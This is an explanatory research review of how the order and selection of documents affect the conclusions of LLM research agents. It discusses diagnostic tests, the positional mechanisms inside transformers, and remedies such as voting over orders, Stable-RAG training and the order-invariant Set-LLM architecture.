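Ordinary agents do not record the probability of opening each document, and it is hard to reconstruct because a language model can express the same action in many ways. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) points out that adding up the probabilities of all of them is infeasible. Xiao and colleagues avoided this problem by having the surrounding software make the random choices. In the ten-round searches, for example, the model only recommended whether to stop. The software turned its recommendation into a probability of 0.75 or 0.10 and drew the decision at random.

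Their software could also select the same document more than once, which a real agent has little reason to do. In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) provide a version that never repeats a document. It uses the scores of documents already read and predictions for the rest, then corrects these predictions using each newly selected document. They warn that simpler adaptations can introduce bias and produce confidence intervals that miss the true value far too often.

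The tester needs a complete list of the documents in the pool, and no such list exists for the open web. If the pool is one-sided, even an accurate estimate of what it supports will be one-sided. For a small pool, it is simpler to score every document and average the scores, which a tester could often do for the medical questions because they had about 16 studies each. For a larger pool, the tester could score a random sample, which requires no information about the agent's choices.

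**Equal weights.** In the experiments, every document counts equally towards the target, whereas a meta-analysis gives more weight to precise studies. If the six studies in the earlier example were scored only +1 or −1 for their direction, their average would be 0, although together they make it 77% probable that the treatment works. McKenzie and Brennan (2024) note in *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook for reviewers, that counting directions ignores the sizes of both the effects and the studies.

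The medical scores have a related weakness. Each score is the estimated probability that a study found a significant increase in the outcome minus the estimated probability that it found a significant decrease. If two studies measure the same effect, only the larger one might reach significance and receive a high score. For this reason, McKenzie and Brennan consider it unacceptable to count studies by significance. CESS could use other weights if the tester fixed them in advance, but its published results use equal weights.

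CESS estimates an average of document scores, not the conclusion the agent writes. Even a good human summary can differ from that average. DeYoung and colleagues give the example of a Cochrane review of ibuprofen for migraine in children. Its meta-analysis found a significant benefit, but the written conclusion was more cautious because the evidence was low-quality and came from two small trials. An agent can read a balanced set of documents and still reach the wrong conclusion, as some models did in Xiao and Yu's tests. CESS would not detect this error because it does not use the agent's report.

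## What instability shows about reliance on presentation

Suppose an agent concludes that a treatment works when study A comes first in its search results, and that it doesn't work when study E comes first. The agent may give too much weight to whatever comes first. But it may also have stopped searching too early, changed its answer by chance, or reached different conclusions because it read different studies. And if the evidence was nearly balanced, a tiny change in its estimate could have reversed the verdict. A tester needs more runs to find out which explanation is right.

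### Telling the explanations apart

If the agent receives all six studies at once and its conclusions still differ more between orders than between repeated runs of the same order, then the position of the studies has influenced how it combined them.

A model can be very sensitive to order and still treat all positions about equally on average. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) reordered the options in multiple-choice questions. When a Llama model reasoned first instead of answering directly, a measure of how much its success depended on the position of the correct option fell from 5.6 to 0.8, but its flip rate showed no clear change, going from about 55% to 53%.

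If order affects the agent's conclusions during a search but not when it has to read every document before concluding, early commitment is the more likely cause. Researchers can also check this in the logs, since early commitment should produce errors mainly in runs where the agent never opened the opposing evidence.

However, a larger order effect during a search is not enough to establish early commitment. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) finds that order sensitivity grows over a series of decisions. If each of ten decisions had an independent 5% chance of changing with the order, at least one would change about 40% of the time, even if the agent kept an open mind throughout. To separate early commitment from this accumulation, the tester can keep the number of steps the same and vary only how early the agent has to state a conclusion.

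If the agent read different studies in the two runs, the tester can apply the reference aggregator to each set. An agent that read only A, B and C should report a probability of 0.94, and one that read only D, E and F should report 0.17. An agent that reports these values has weighed its evidence correctly, and any fault is in how it searched for studies.

Near balance explains why a small shift in the estimate reversed the verdict, but not why the estimate shifted. When near balance is the reason for reversals, estimates move about as much on clear questions as on close ones, but verdicts change only on the close ones. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) reports this pattern of verdict changes for a small model with 0.6 billion parameters. Two orders led to different answers 72% of the time on the multiple-choice questions where the model's two most probable options were closest in probability,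 and never on those where the gap was widest.

As the paper acknowledges, this relation is partly built in, because the gap and the flips come from the same model. The relation also weakened when the researchers compressed the model to 4 bits per weight. Two orders then led to different answers 51% of the time, even on the questions that had been clearest for the uncompressed model.

The table lists what a tester may infer from each pattern of results. Several patterns can occur in the same agent.

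| Result of the tests | What a tester may infer | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Runs on identical input disagree as often as runs in different orders | Chance is enough to explain the changes | Whether there is an order effect too small for the test to detect |
| With all documents supplied at once, runs disagree more across orders than on identical input | Position influences how the agent combines evidence | Whether the agent favours early or late documents |
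| Order matters during a search but not when the agent must read every document before concluding | The agent probably commits too early | Whether it would look for the missing evidence if it had more time |
| Estimates shift about equally on all questions, but verdicts change only on close ones | Near balance turns small shifts into reversals | What causes the shifts |
| The agent read different documents in each run, and each conclusion matches the reference aggregator for those documents | The agent responded correctly to the loss of evidence | Whether the search favours one side |
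| The conclusion survives both reordering and the removal of decisive evidence | The agent does not rely on that evidence | Whether the answer comes from memory, from the wording of the question or from a habit of hedging |
| The conclusion survives reordering but changes as it should without the decisive evidence | The agent relies on that evidence | Whether it uses the rest of the evidence well |

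### Causes inside the model

Most language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates every token's internal representation with a weighted mix of information from other tokens. Order matters because positional encoding supplies each token's place in the text, and a causal mask restricts each token to information from itself and earlier tokens. If study A comes before study E, the model can use A while processing E, but not E while processing A.

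Chlon and colleagues tested the role of positional encoding by changing the position numbers in Qwen2.5-7B while leaving its weights and the text alone. The model had to predict the next symbol from 16 examples whose order didn't matter. When the researchers restarted the numbering within each example, the numbers no longer indicated each example's place in the list. The variance of the model's predictions across orders fell by a factor of about 21, so the typical shift fell by a factor of about 4.6. The predictions became slightly worse, with log loss rising from 0.616 to 0.636. When the researchers instead gave each example a random starting number, the variance stayed as high as before.

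This is good causal evidence because only the position numbers changed. The causal mask stayed in place, so it seems to produce little order sensitivity by itself in this model and task.

The researchers also trained small transformers from scratch on random sequences of zeros and ones, with one of four kinds of positional encoding or with none. The variance across orders was between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶ with encoding and about 10⁻¹⁶ without it, which is no more than rounding error. They conclude that order sensitivity comes from the encoding, not the architecture.

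That conclusion is too broad for ordinary language models. The small transformers combined their tokens without regard to order unless an encoding was present, so the result without encoding follows from the design. The experiment doesn't show what a causal mask would do. Even the highest variance corresponds to a typical shift of about 0.1 percentage points, far less than most order effects that testers find in agents.

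Theoretical work gives the causal mask a larger role. Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, calculate how much attention each position receives in total. If every token divides its attention equally among the tokens available to it, position j in a text of n tokens receives

Φ(j) = L × (1/j + 1/(j + 1) + … + 1/n)

where L is the number of layers. In a text of six tokens, the first receives 2.45 per layer and the last 0.17. The first token contributes to the processing of all six, while the last contributes only to its own.

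From this they derive a theorem that primacy bias is unavoidable in such models. The theorem proves less than its name suggests, because it defines primacy bias as any difference between the predictions for a text and for its reversal, so a preference for late evidence would count too. It also assumes that the model's output depends on position. It therefore proves only that order matters for at least one input, and it sets no minimum for how much. The paper's experiments do show stronger anchoring on numbers that appear earlier, but they used models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, which newer ones have long since replaced.

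Other theories include forces that pull in the opposite direction. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) shows that the causal mask favours early tokens while common positional encodings favour nearby ones, which are the latest tokens when the model is at the end of a prompt. The balance depends on the model. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) notes that, according to a proof for a simplified transformer, attention should concentrate entirely on the first token as layers are added. This doesn't happen in large modern models, so the paper's theory includes the connections that carry each token's earlier representation forward through the layers.

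Sequential processing makes order effects possible, but their size depends heavily on the task. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, had three language models write out their reasoning, then shuffled the lines and asked for the answer. Accuracy changed by at most 1 percentage point on competition mathematics but fell by 2 to 10 points on programming problems. A finished mathematical argument usually contains the answer, so the model only has to find it, whereas a program has to be assembled from its parts.

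### "Lost in the middle" and later findings

In the best-known study of position, Liu and colleagues (2023) placed the document containing an answer at different points among other documents. Models did best when it came first or last and worst when it was in the middle. *Self-Describing Structured Data with Dual-Layer Guidance* (2026) recounts that this U-shaped pattern, known as "lost in the middle", appeared in GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude-1.3 and two open models, and that models built for long texts showed it too. *Make Position Uninformative* (2026) finds that moving the answer from the first to the fifteenth of 20 documents lowers the accuracy of Vicuna-7B, an older open model, from 62.8% to 51.3%.

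Later researchers traced part of the pattern to attention. According to *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026), Hsieh and colleagues found that models attend more to both ends of a text regardless of its content, and that subtracting this bias improved their use of documents in the middle.

The U shape is not universal. *Lost at the End* (2026) finds an advantage for early material when models answer questions using both images and text, and cites work showing that the direction of the bias differs between model families. Experiments by Igoe and colleagues and by Banerjee and colleagues suggest that newer models have only small average preferences and rarely miss a fact because of its position.

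The original experiment is also a limited guide to synthesis because it measured whether a model could find one relevant document. An agent weighing studies A and E has already found both, and any error may come from how it resolves the conflict between them.

### Sorting flips by their apparent cause

To find out why order had changed a model's answers, Paruchuri and colleagues gave a language model judge short excerpts of the model's six answers and asked it to choose one of six labels, including "positional anchoring", "hallucination" and "content rationalization". Content rationalization means that the model used the content of the evidence or the answer options to argue for whichever answer it gave. The judge chose this label for 58% of 126 flips, taken from two sets of questions with reordered answer options and one with reordered evidence passages.

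Three judges from different companies then labelled a wider sample of 225 flips. Their agreement was only fair, with a multi-rater kappa of about 0.3. They also did not see the full questions, so they often could not tell whether an argument was sound.

The labels describe what the model wrote, which may not be why its conclusion changed. A model could lean towards study A because it came first, then write a sensible paragraph about A's large sample. The judge would label this as rationalization even though position caused it. The researchers call the labels diagnostic, not causal. A useful control would be to also label changes between runs on identical input. If rationalization were equally common there, the label would not be evidence of anything specific to order.

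### Confidence and the risk of a flip

If models were less confident on questions where order could change their answer, readers would have some warning. Paruchuri and colleagues tested this with seven models on medical questions. Each model received three passages one at a time, stated its confidence from 0 to 1 after each, and then gave a final answer. The researchers compared the flip rate with the doubt the model expressed after the third passage:

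mismatch = flip rate − (1 − confidence)

The mismatch ranged from 8.8 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.1 for ChatGPT 5.4-mini, so every model expressed less doubt than its flip rate seemed to warrant.

These figures exaggerate the problem, because confidence concerns a single answer, while the flip rate counts any disagreement among six. Suppose a model gives the correct answer in 90% of orders and the same wrong answer in the rest, and always states a confidence of 0.9. Its confidence is exactly right, but it has a 47% chance of at least one disagreement over six orders, so its mismatch is 37 points. A fairer test would compare stated confidence with how often two orders disagree.

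Even if a model's confidence is too high or too low, it can still help identify unstable answers. *Maya a1* (2026) studied a model that selects from a list of options without generating text. The model's flip rate was 54% on the third of questions where it was least confident, 16% on the middle third and 8% on the most confident third. Even among the most confident fifth, 2.6% flipped.

### Stable because the evidence is ignored

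An agent that ignores its documents will pass every order test. It may have learned the answer in training, or it may always give the same cautious verdict, such as "more research is needed." Stability is therefore a sign of good synthesis only if removing decisive evidence changes the conclusion.

Models often answer standard test questions from memory. In *Think Big, Search Small* (2026), DeepSeek answered 36.7% of 3,869 questions exactly right without any documents, and Qwen3-32B answered 18.6%. Questions that an agent can answer from memory make it look more stable than it is. If an agent answers 37% of questions from memory and flips on 20% of the others, its overall flip rate is only about 13%. A tester can first run every question without documents, then report flip rates separately for the questions the agent answered correctly in that run.

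An agent may also be less likely to read material that is familiar. In *The Library Theorem* (2026), an agent looked up entries in an indexed collection. It found every value in a collection of 500 when the entries were numbers it could not have known, but its accuracy on encyclopedia entries collapsed once the collection reached 200. The paper's explanation is that the model generated plausible answers from memory before it had finished looking them up.

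In fact-checking experiments by Deng and colleagues, models often kept their verdicts after the sentences they had cited were deleted. To look for signs that a model was answering from memory, the researchers recorded its internal state just before it answered, both with the documents and with only the claim. As they deleted cited sentences, the state with documents moved towards the claim-only state on most datasets.

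Some of this movement is unsurprising, since a text with fewer sentences is more like a text with none. The comparison with a model retrained on examples with the evidence removed is more informative. The retrained model's internal state moved less, and on two of the four datasets the difference was clear by the second deletion. This fits the explanation that the original model fell back on memory, though it doesn't prove that the movement caused the verdicts.

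An agent may also notice that evidence is missing and act anyway. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tested three agents on 43 tasks in which they had to check records before acting. Withholding a decisive record reduced how often they acted by 37 to 45 percentage points, but they still acted in 66 runs, about half of those where it was withheld. In 65 of the 66, they called the tool that should have returned the record, though not necessarily before acting.

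On the 22 tasks where the researchers could instead change a record to rule out the action, the agents acted 55 to 70 points less often. The comparison is rough because the tasks were not all the same, but an explicit contradiction seems to influence the agents more than missing evidence does. A tester could use both methods on the six studies by deleting study A in one run and reversing its finding in another.

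A conclusion can also survive the removal of evidence because the agent works out the answer independently. When Chen and colleagues deleted the written reasoning entirely, DeepSeek-V3.1 still solved 46% of the mathematics problems if it could write freely, but none if it had to answer at once. This is legitimate for mathematics, but for the six studies, the tester needs a question that the agent cannot answer by reasoning alone.

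Chlon, Karim and Awada (2025), in *Predictable Compression Failures*, describe a model that does respond to its evidence. They gave the model four passages each time and varied how many supported the answer. As this number rose from zero to three, the model attempted an answer 37.5 percentage points more often, and its accuracy on those attempts rose by 45.6 points. Keeping the number of passages fixed matters because a shorter text could itself change the model's behaviour.

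### Whether flips on close questions matter

One objection to order tests is that many flips are harmless. If the six studies had added up to +0.1 instead of +1.2, the probability that the treatment works would be 0.525. An agent that picked the wrong side would lower its chance of being right by only 5 percentage points, which hardly matters for one decision with equal stakes on both sides.

When the evidence is almost evenly balanced, the agent's report should express doubt. If the agent had described the evidence that way in both orders, its conclusion would not have changed. If it concludes in one report that the treatment works and in the other that it doesn't, at least one report is much firmer than the evidence allows. The agent has then misreported its uncertainty, even if its underlying estimate barely changed.

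This reply is convincing, but some cases will still be close even if the agent can answer "undecided". If the agent must call anything between 0.4 and 0.6 undecided, a shift from 0.59 to 0.61 changes the label. Testers should report such changes separately from reversals, which are more serious. The objection also applies only to small shifts, because the closeness of a question can't explain a move from 0.9 to 0.2.

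Paruchuri and colleagues argue that borderline questions do not drive their results, because the six closed models ranked in the same order on the full set of questions as on the questions with no flips. But the ranking could stay the same even if every flip occurred on a borderline question. Settling this would require comparing flip rates across questions where the balance of evidence is known.

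Chlon, Karim and Awada turn the reply into a rule for when a model should answer. They estimate how much information the evidence provides, averaged over several orders, and compare it with how much the model would need to reach a chosen level of reliability, starting from its least favourable order. If the evidence provides too little, the model abstains. In a test on 528 questions, the 95% intervals were 0% to 0.7% for unsupported answers and 21% to 28% for abstentions. However, the rule depends on a trusted way of checking answers, which a research agent often lacks on a contested question.

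Small shifts can also do more harm together than separately. If a search engine usually ranks favourable studies first, an agent with a slight preference for early evidence will tend to decide close questions in favour of the treatment. Each verdict would be defensible, but someone who relied on hundreds of them would form too favourable a view of medical treatments in general.

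## Reducing dependence on order and selection

If a search engine usually ranks favourable studies first, a developer can shuffle the documents before the agent reads them, so that the ranking no longer biases many verdicts in the same direction. Shuffling takes almost no effort, but each verdict then depends on a random order instead of the engine's. Making verdicts less dependent on order takes more work, such as running the agent several times, changing its instructions, retraining it or altering how the model processes text.

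### Combining answers from several orders

A developer can run the agent on the evidence in several orders and keep the most common answer, or have the agent abstain when the answers differ. Paruchuri and colleagues compared these policies on the two Gemini models, averaging over 26 combinations of model, kind of order and dataset.

| Policy | Runs per question | Accuracy on answered questions | Share answered |
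|---|---|---|---|
| One order | 1 | 0.629 | 100% |
| Two orders, abstain if they disagree | 2 | 0.648 | 79.7% |
| Majority of three orders | 3 | 0.648 | 100% |
| Majority of six orders | 6 | 0.640 | 100% |

Abstaining takes little compute, but it raises accuracy on the answered questions by only 1.9 percentage points and leaves a fifth of the questions unanswered. If an abstention counts as an error, accuracy falls below that of a single run. The researchers report about 0.59, while multiplying average coverage by average accuracy on the answered questions gives 0.52. These figures can differ because coverage varies between datasets. The policy therefore makes sense only if a person or a more thorough search takes over the unanswered questions. It also misses some unstable questions. On text datasets, two runs detected 47% to 80% of the questions whose answers differed across six orders.

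Voting strengthens whatever answer the model gives most often. If a model is right in 70% of orders, a majority of three independent runs is right 78% of the time, but if it is right in only 30% of orders, the majority is right 22% of the time. On a mixed set of questions, these gains and losses partly cancel, which may be why voting helped so little. Six votes did slightly worse than three, possibly by chance or because six votes can tie. If the agent states probabilities, averaging them is better than voting, because a vote ignores how confident each answer was.

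Combining orders has worked better for judges that choose the best of several answers. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Found in the Middle*, had a model rank a list repeatedly in shuffled orders, then computed the ranking closest to all the results. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation*, apply the idea to factual accuracy. A judge receives four candidate answers in several orders. Each time, it scores every answer from 0 to 100, ranks them and marks those that are suitably cautious. The consensus score of an answer is

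0.50 × average score + 0.25 × rank score + 0.20 × top share + 0.05 × caution share

The rank score is 100 for an answer that always ranks first and 0 for one that always ranks last. The top share is the percentage of orders in which the answer has the highest score, and the caution share is the percentage in which the judge marks it as suitably cautious. The exact weights matter little, since eight different sets all gave accuracies between 88.67% and 90.00% with GPT-5.4 as the judge.

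The table shows how often the judge chose the correct answer on 300 questions.

| Method | Calls per question | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One order | 1 | 86.00% | 86.33% |
| The same order seven times | 7 | 86.00% | 86.67% |
| Three orders | 3 | 89.33% | 87.00% |
| Seven orders | 7 | 89.33% | 88.00% |
| Seven orders, three times over | 21 | 91.33% | 89.67% |

The main result, a rise from 86.00% to 91.33% for GPT-5.4, comes from the last row and so took 21 calls per question. A single set of seven orders gained 3.33 points, as did three orders. Repeating the same order seven times gained nothing, which is good evidence that changing the order produced the improvement. The result for Claude is less certain, because its choice improved on 17 questions and got worse on 7, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time.

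The same model reads the same answers in every order, so its errors tend to coincide, and a majority vote corrects fewer of them than it would if they were independent. With independent errors, a judge that chose the best answer in 70% of orders would be wrong only 13% of the time after a majority vote over seven orders. The experiment also reordered candidate answers rather than evidence. One of the four candidates is normally correct, whereas a research agent's documents may not contain enough information to answer the question.

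A judge that compares only two options can evaluate them in both orders. In *Rehearse* (2026), judges predict which proposed changes to an AI experiment will work, and a verdict counts only if it is the same in both orders. This reduced the spread between repeated runs from 5.1 to 1.7 points but left some pairs undecided.

Repeating a research agent's entire search seven times takes a lot of computation. Saving the documents from one search and repeating only the final synthesis, with the documents in a different order each time, takes less. This reduces errors in how the agent combines the documents, but it can't add a study that the search missed.

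### Changing the instructions and the notes

The model can also restate the evidence in a standard form before answering, such as a table with one row for each of the six studies. Paruchuri and colleagues tested this approach with six orders per question.

| Questions | Model | Flip rate before | Flip rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical text | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Medical text | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.26 | 0.30 |
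| General multiple choice (MMLU-Pro) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Common sense | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Visual mathematics | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Visual mathematics | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Only one of these six results is a clear improvement, and it is uncertain. With 100 questions, the 95% interval for the 12-point drop would be roughly ±12 points if the two rates are treated as independent. In the same-order control described earlier, the same model had a flip rate of only 0.20 on shuffled passages from the same medical dataset, so differences in setup may affect the flip rate almost as much as the remedy does.

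The model's restatement may already depend on the order in which it read the documents, which is also a reason to expect limited success. Ordinary software could avoid this problem by sorting the documents by title before the model reads them.

Other changes to the prompt did no better. Telling five models that order was irrelevant raised their flip rates by 2 points on average. Adding a step in which the model reconciled several passes over the restated evidence raised the flip rate on medical questions from 0.18 to 0.29 for Pro and from 0.30 to 0.40 for Flash. Raising Pro's reasoning limit from about 1,000 to 24,000 tokens was more useful, lowering its flip rate on medical questions from 0.41 to 0.28. On the easier MMLU-Pro questions, the rate stayed at about 0.11 while the model used more reasoning tokens.

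A search agent can also organise its evidence as it searches. In *Finding What Matters*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) have an agent keep an index of keywords and the relations between them, for example that the band Coldplay formed in 1996. The agent retrieves five documents at a time for up to four rounds. After each round, it updates the index and uses it to decide whether to search again and what to search for. It then answers from the index and all the original documents.

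The researchers shuffled the retrieved documents five times on HotpotQA, using the small model Qwen2.5-7B. They scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely its words matched the reference answer. The standard deviation of the average score across shuffles fell from 1.77 without the index to 0.96 with it. Over four datasets, the average score was 47.8 with the index, 38.8 without it and 36.3 when the agent built the index only after the last round. These are averages over many questions, so changes in individual answers could have cancelled out. The index records only facts, so the result may not apply to notes that contain a running verdict.

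### Training on many orders

Zhang and colleagues used their test of all 120 orders of five documents to develop Stable-RAG, a three-stage method that trains a model to give the correct answer whatever the order.

1. **Find the different answers.** The model reads the documents in all 120 orders. Instead of generating 120 answers, the software records the model's internal state just before each answer and groups similar states. It then generates one answer from the most central state in each group.
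2. **Build pairs of answers.** The software compares these answers with the known correct one and chooses a preferred and a rejected answer, as in the table below.
3. **Train on the pairs.** A standard method called direct preference optimization raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

| Answers across the orders | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
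| All correct | Not used for training | Not used for training |
| Some correct | Most frequent correct answer | Most frequent wrong answer |
| All wrong, answer absent from the documents | "I don't know" | Most frequent wrong answer |
| All wrong, answer present in the documents | Correct answer | "I don't know" |

Grouping the states cuts the work of checking answers to about a third of what checking all 120 orders would take. The model still has to read the documents in every order, which is practical only for short lists. After training, though, it needs only one run per question.

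The next table gives the share of Llama-3-8B's responses that contained the correct answer. Ordinary preference training uses the same optimization method but does not compare answers across different orders of the evidence.

| Dataset | Untrained | Ordinary preference training | Stable-RAG | Stable-RAG, documents shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 40.8% | 44.8% | 48.1% | 47.2% |
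| TriviaQA | 63.9% | 68.0% | 72.1% | 71.8% |
| HotpotQA | 30.7% | 36.0% | 38.9% | 37.5% |

Ordinary preference training produced at least half of the improvement on each dataset, and comparing orders added about 3 to 4 points. Qwen3-8B improved less, by 1.5 to 2.6 points in total with the same search method.

The trained model's accuracy barely fell when the researchers shuffled the documents, but the model was still far from stable. In a harsher test on Natural Questions, they fixed the position of the document containing the answer and reordered the rest. After training, reordering produced a wrong answer in 28% of cases when that document came first, down from 51%, and in 73% when it came last, down from 84%.

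### Building order invariance into the model

*Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) changes the positional encoding and causal mask of an ordinary transformer, the two parts that convey order, so that the order of a set of texts cannot affect the model's output.

Suppose the six studies follow a question that takes up positions 0 to 9. An ordinary model numbers the words of the first study from 10 and continues the count through the remaining studies. Set-LLM numbers every study from 10, so the numbers show the order of words within a study but not the order of the studies.

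If studies shared position numbers and every word could draw on every other word, the model could not distinguish "A was large" and "E was small" from "A was small" and "E was large", because the same words would have the same position numbers in both pairs. Set-LLM therefore blocks attention between words in different studies. The words of the question and the answer can still draw on all the studies.

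The proof follows one attention layer. Let X be a table with one row for each word's internal representation, A the attention weights and W a fixed matrix that the model has learned. The layer's output is AXW. Shuffling the studies rearranges the rows of X, which is the same as multiplying X by a permutation matrix P. Each word keeps its position number and may attend to the same words as before, so the attention weights become PAPᵀ, where Pᵀ reverses the rearrangement. The new output is

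(PAPᵀ)(PX)W = P(AXW)

because PᵀP leaves everything in place. The output therefore contains the same rows as before, in the new order. This holds for every layer, and since the shuffle doesn't move the words of the answer, the model's probabilities for the answer stay the same.

Egressy and Stühmer tested Set-LLM on multiple-choice questions. On the science exam ARC-Challenge, an ordinary fine-tuned Gemma 2B averaged 56% over all orders of the options but answered only 27% of the questions correctly in every order. Set-LLM scored 65% on both measures, compared with about 60% for a vote among an ordinary model's answers across all 24 orders. Across five small models and four datasets, Set-LLM beat voting in 16 of 20 comparisons with only one run. However, the developer must be able to change and retrain the model and run it with 32-bit arithmetic, because rounding errors at lower precision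 can depend on the order of calculation. *Positional Overload* (2025) also gives several texts the same positions, and its method can let a model handle longer texts without further training.

The proof assumes that both orders contain the same documents. An agent that opens different studies in two runs may legitimately reach different conclusions. Set-LLM could process the titles on a results page as a set, so that their rank would not influence which one the agent opens. But the search engine would still determine which studies appear on the page, and a delay could still determine which results arrive before the agent writes its next query. The guarantee also does not apply to the agent's notes and earlier queries, which are ordinary ordered text.

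### Reducing dependence on selection

A developer can make an agent's conclusion depend less on which documents it happens to open by requiring it to read more of them before deciding. Waiting for all six documents removed most of the order effect in the experiment by Ren and colleagues. However, Chen, Ke and colleagues (2026) found in *ReFilter* that as they supplied more passages, the chance of including the necessary evidence kept rising, but the accuracy of the answers peaked and then fell.

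Their remedy weights each word of each passage by its relevance to the question, then multiplies this by a second weight that depends only on the word's place in the list of results. This lets the model learn that highly ranked passages are usually more useful. That may be sensible for a question about facts, but it builds in the dependence on rank that Set-LLM removes.

Other remedies address the search itself. DeepRewind delays conclusions that the agent reaches too early, and statistical correction for selective reading estimates what the whole pool of evidence supports. A developer could also run several searches with differently ordered results, combine all the documents they find and have the agent write one conclusion from the combined set. This would reduce the influence of any one search, but it would not recover a document that every search misses.

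### Better at weighing evidence or only more constant

An agent can become more stable without getting any better at weighing evidence. If an order test supplies the documents directly, sorting them by title would remove all order effects, because the agent would receive the same text every time. An agent that favoured early documents would still do so, but they would always be the same documents. Similarly, an intermediate version of Egressy and Stühmer's model ignores the order of all words. It was perfectly stable on ARC-Challenge but scored only 32%, where guessing would score 25%.

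Developers should therefore report stability and accuracy separately. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026), which trains models to resist changes in order, reports accuracy, consistency and a combined measure. When a model judges two answers, the combined measure counts its judgment as correct only if it makes the right choice in both orders. For multiple-choice questions, only the model's most common choice across 24 orders has to be right, so a model that is right in 13 orders and wrong in 11 gets full marks for that question.

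Stable-RAG's training rewards correct answers rather than merely consistent ones, and its accuracy rose. Rewarding the most common answer would also have reinforced consistent mistakes. But the questions have short factual answers, so higher accuracy may mean that the model finds the right passage more reliably, not that it weighs conflicting studies better. When Zhang and colleagues withheld all documents on 1,000 questions that the original model could not answer by itself, the trained model abstained on only 21.8% of them. It abstained on 0.5% when trained without the examples that preferred "I don't know" for missing evidence.

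A subset test on questions held out from training could distinguish the two kinds of improvement. The next table shows three invented agents that judge the six studies, with the correct probabilities in the top row.

| Agent | All six, A first | All six, E first | Without A, B first | Without A, E first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Before training | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
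| Trained, better at weighing | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Trained, only more constant | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Both trained agents pass the order test and are right when they have all six studies. Only removing study A distinguishes them. The log odds should then fall by 1.6, but the constant agent's fall by about 0.1. Its training has made it less responsive to evidence.

To run this test on a real model, a tester could take the following steps before and after training.

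1. Choose new questions about fictional subjects, with a reference aggregator that gives the correct conclusion for every subset.
2. Replace the removed study with a neutral document of similar length.
3. Include some changes that should reverse the verdict, some that should move it slightly and some, such as a repeated report, that should not move it at all.
4. Present each version in several orders, and compare both the flip rate and the slope of the agent's changes against the correct ones.

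When the flip rate falls, the model has become better at using the evidence if the slope also moves closer to 1, but has only become more constant if the slope moves towards 0.

The subset test loses its value if developers also train on it. The fact-checking model that Deng and colleagues retrained responded correctly to missing evidence, but a model could learn to do this by recognising how a document looks after text has been removed. A tester can guard against this by keeping one kind of change out of training, such as reversing study A's result while leaving the study in place.
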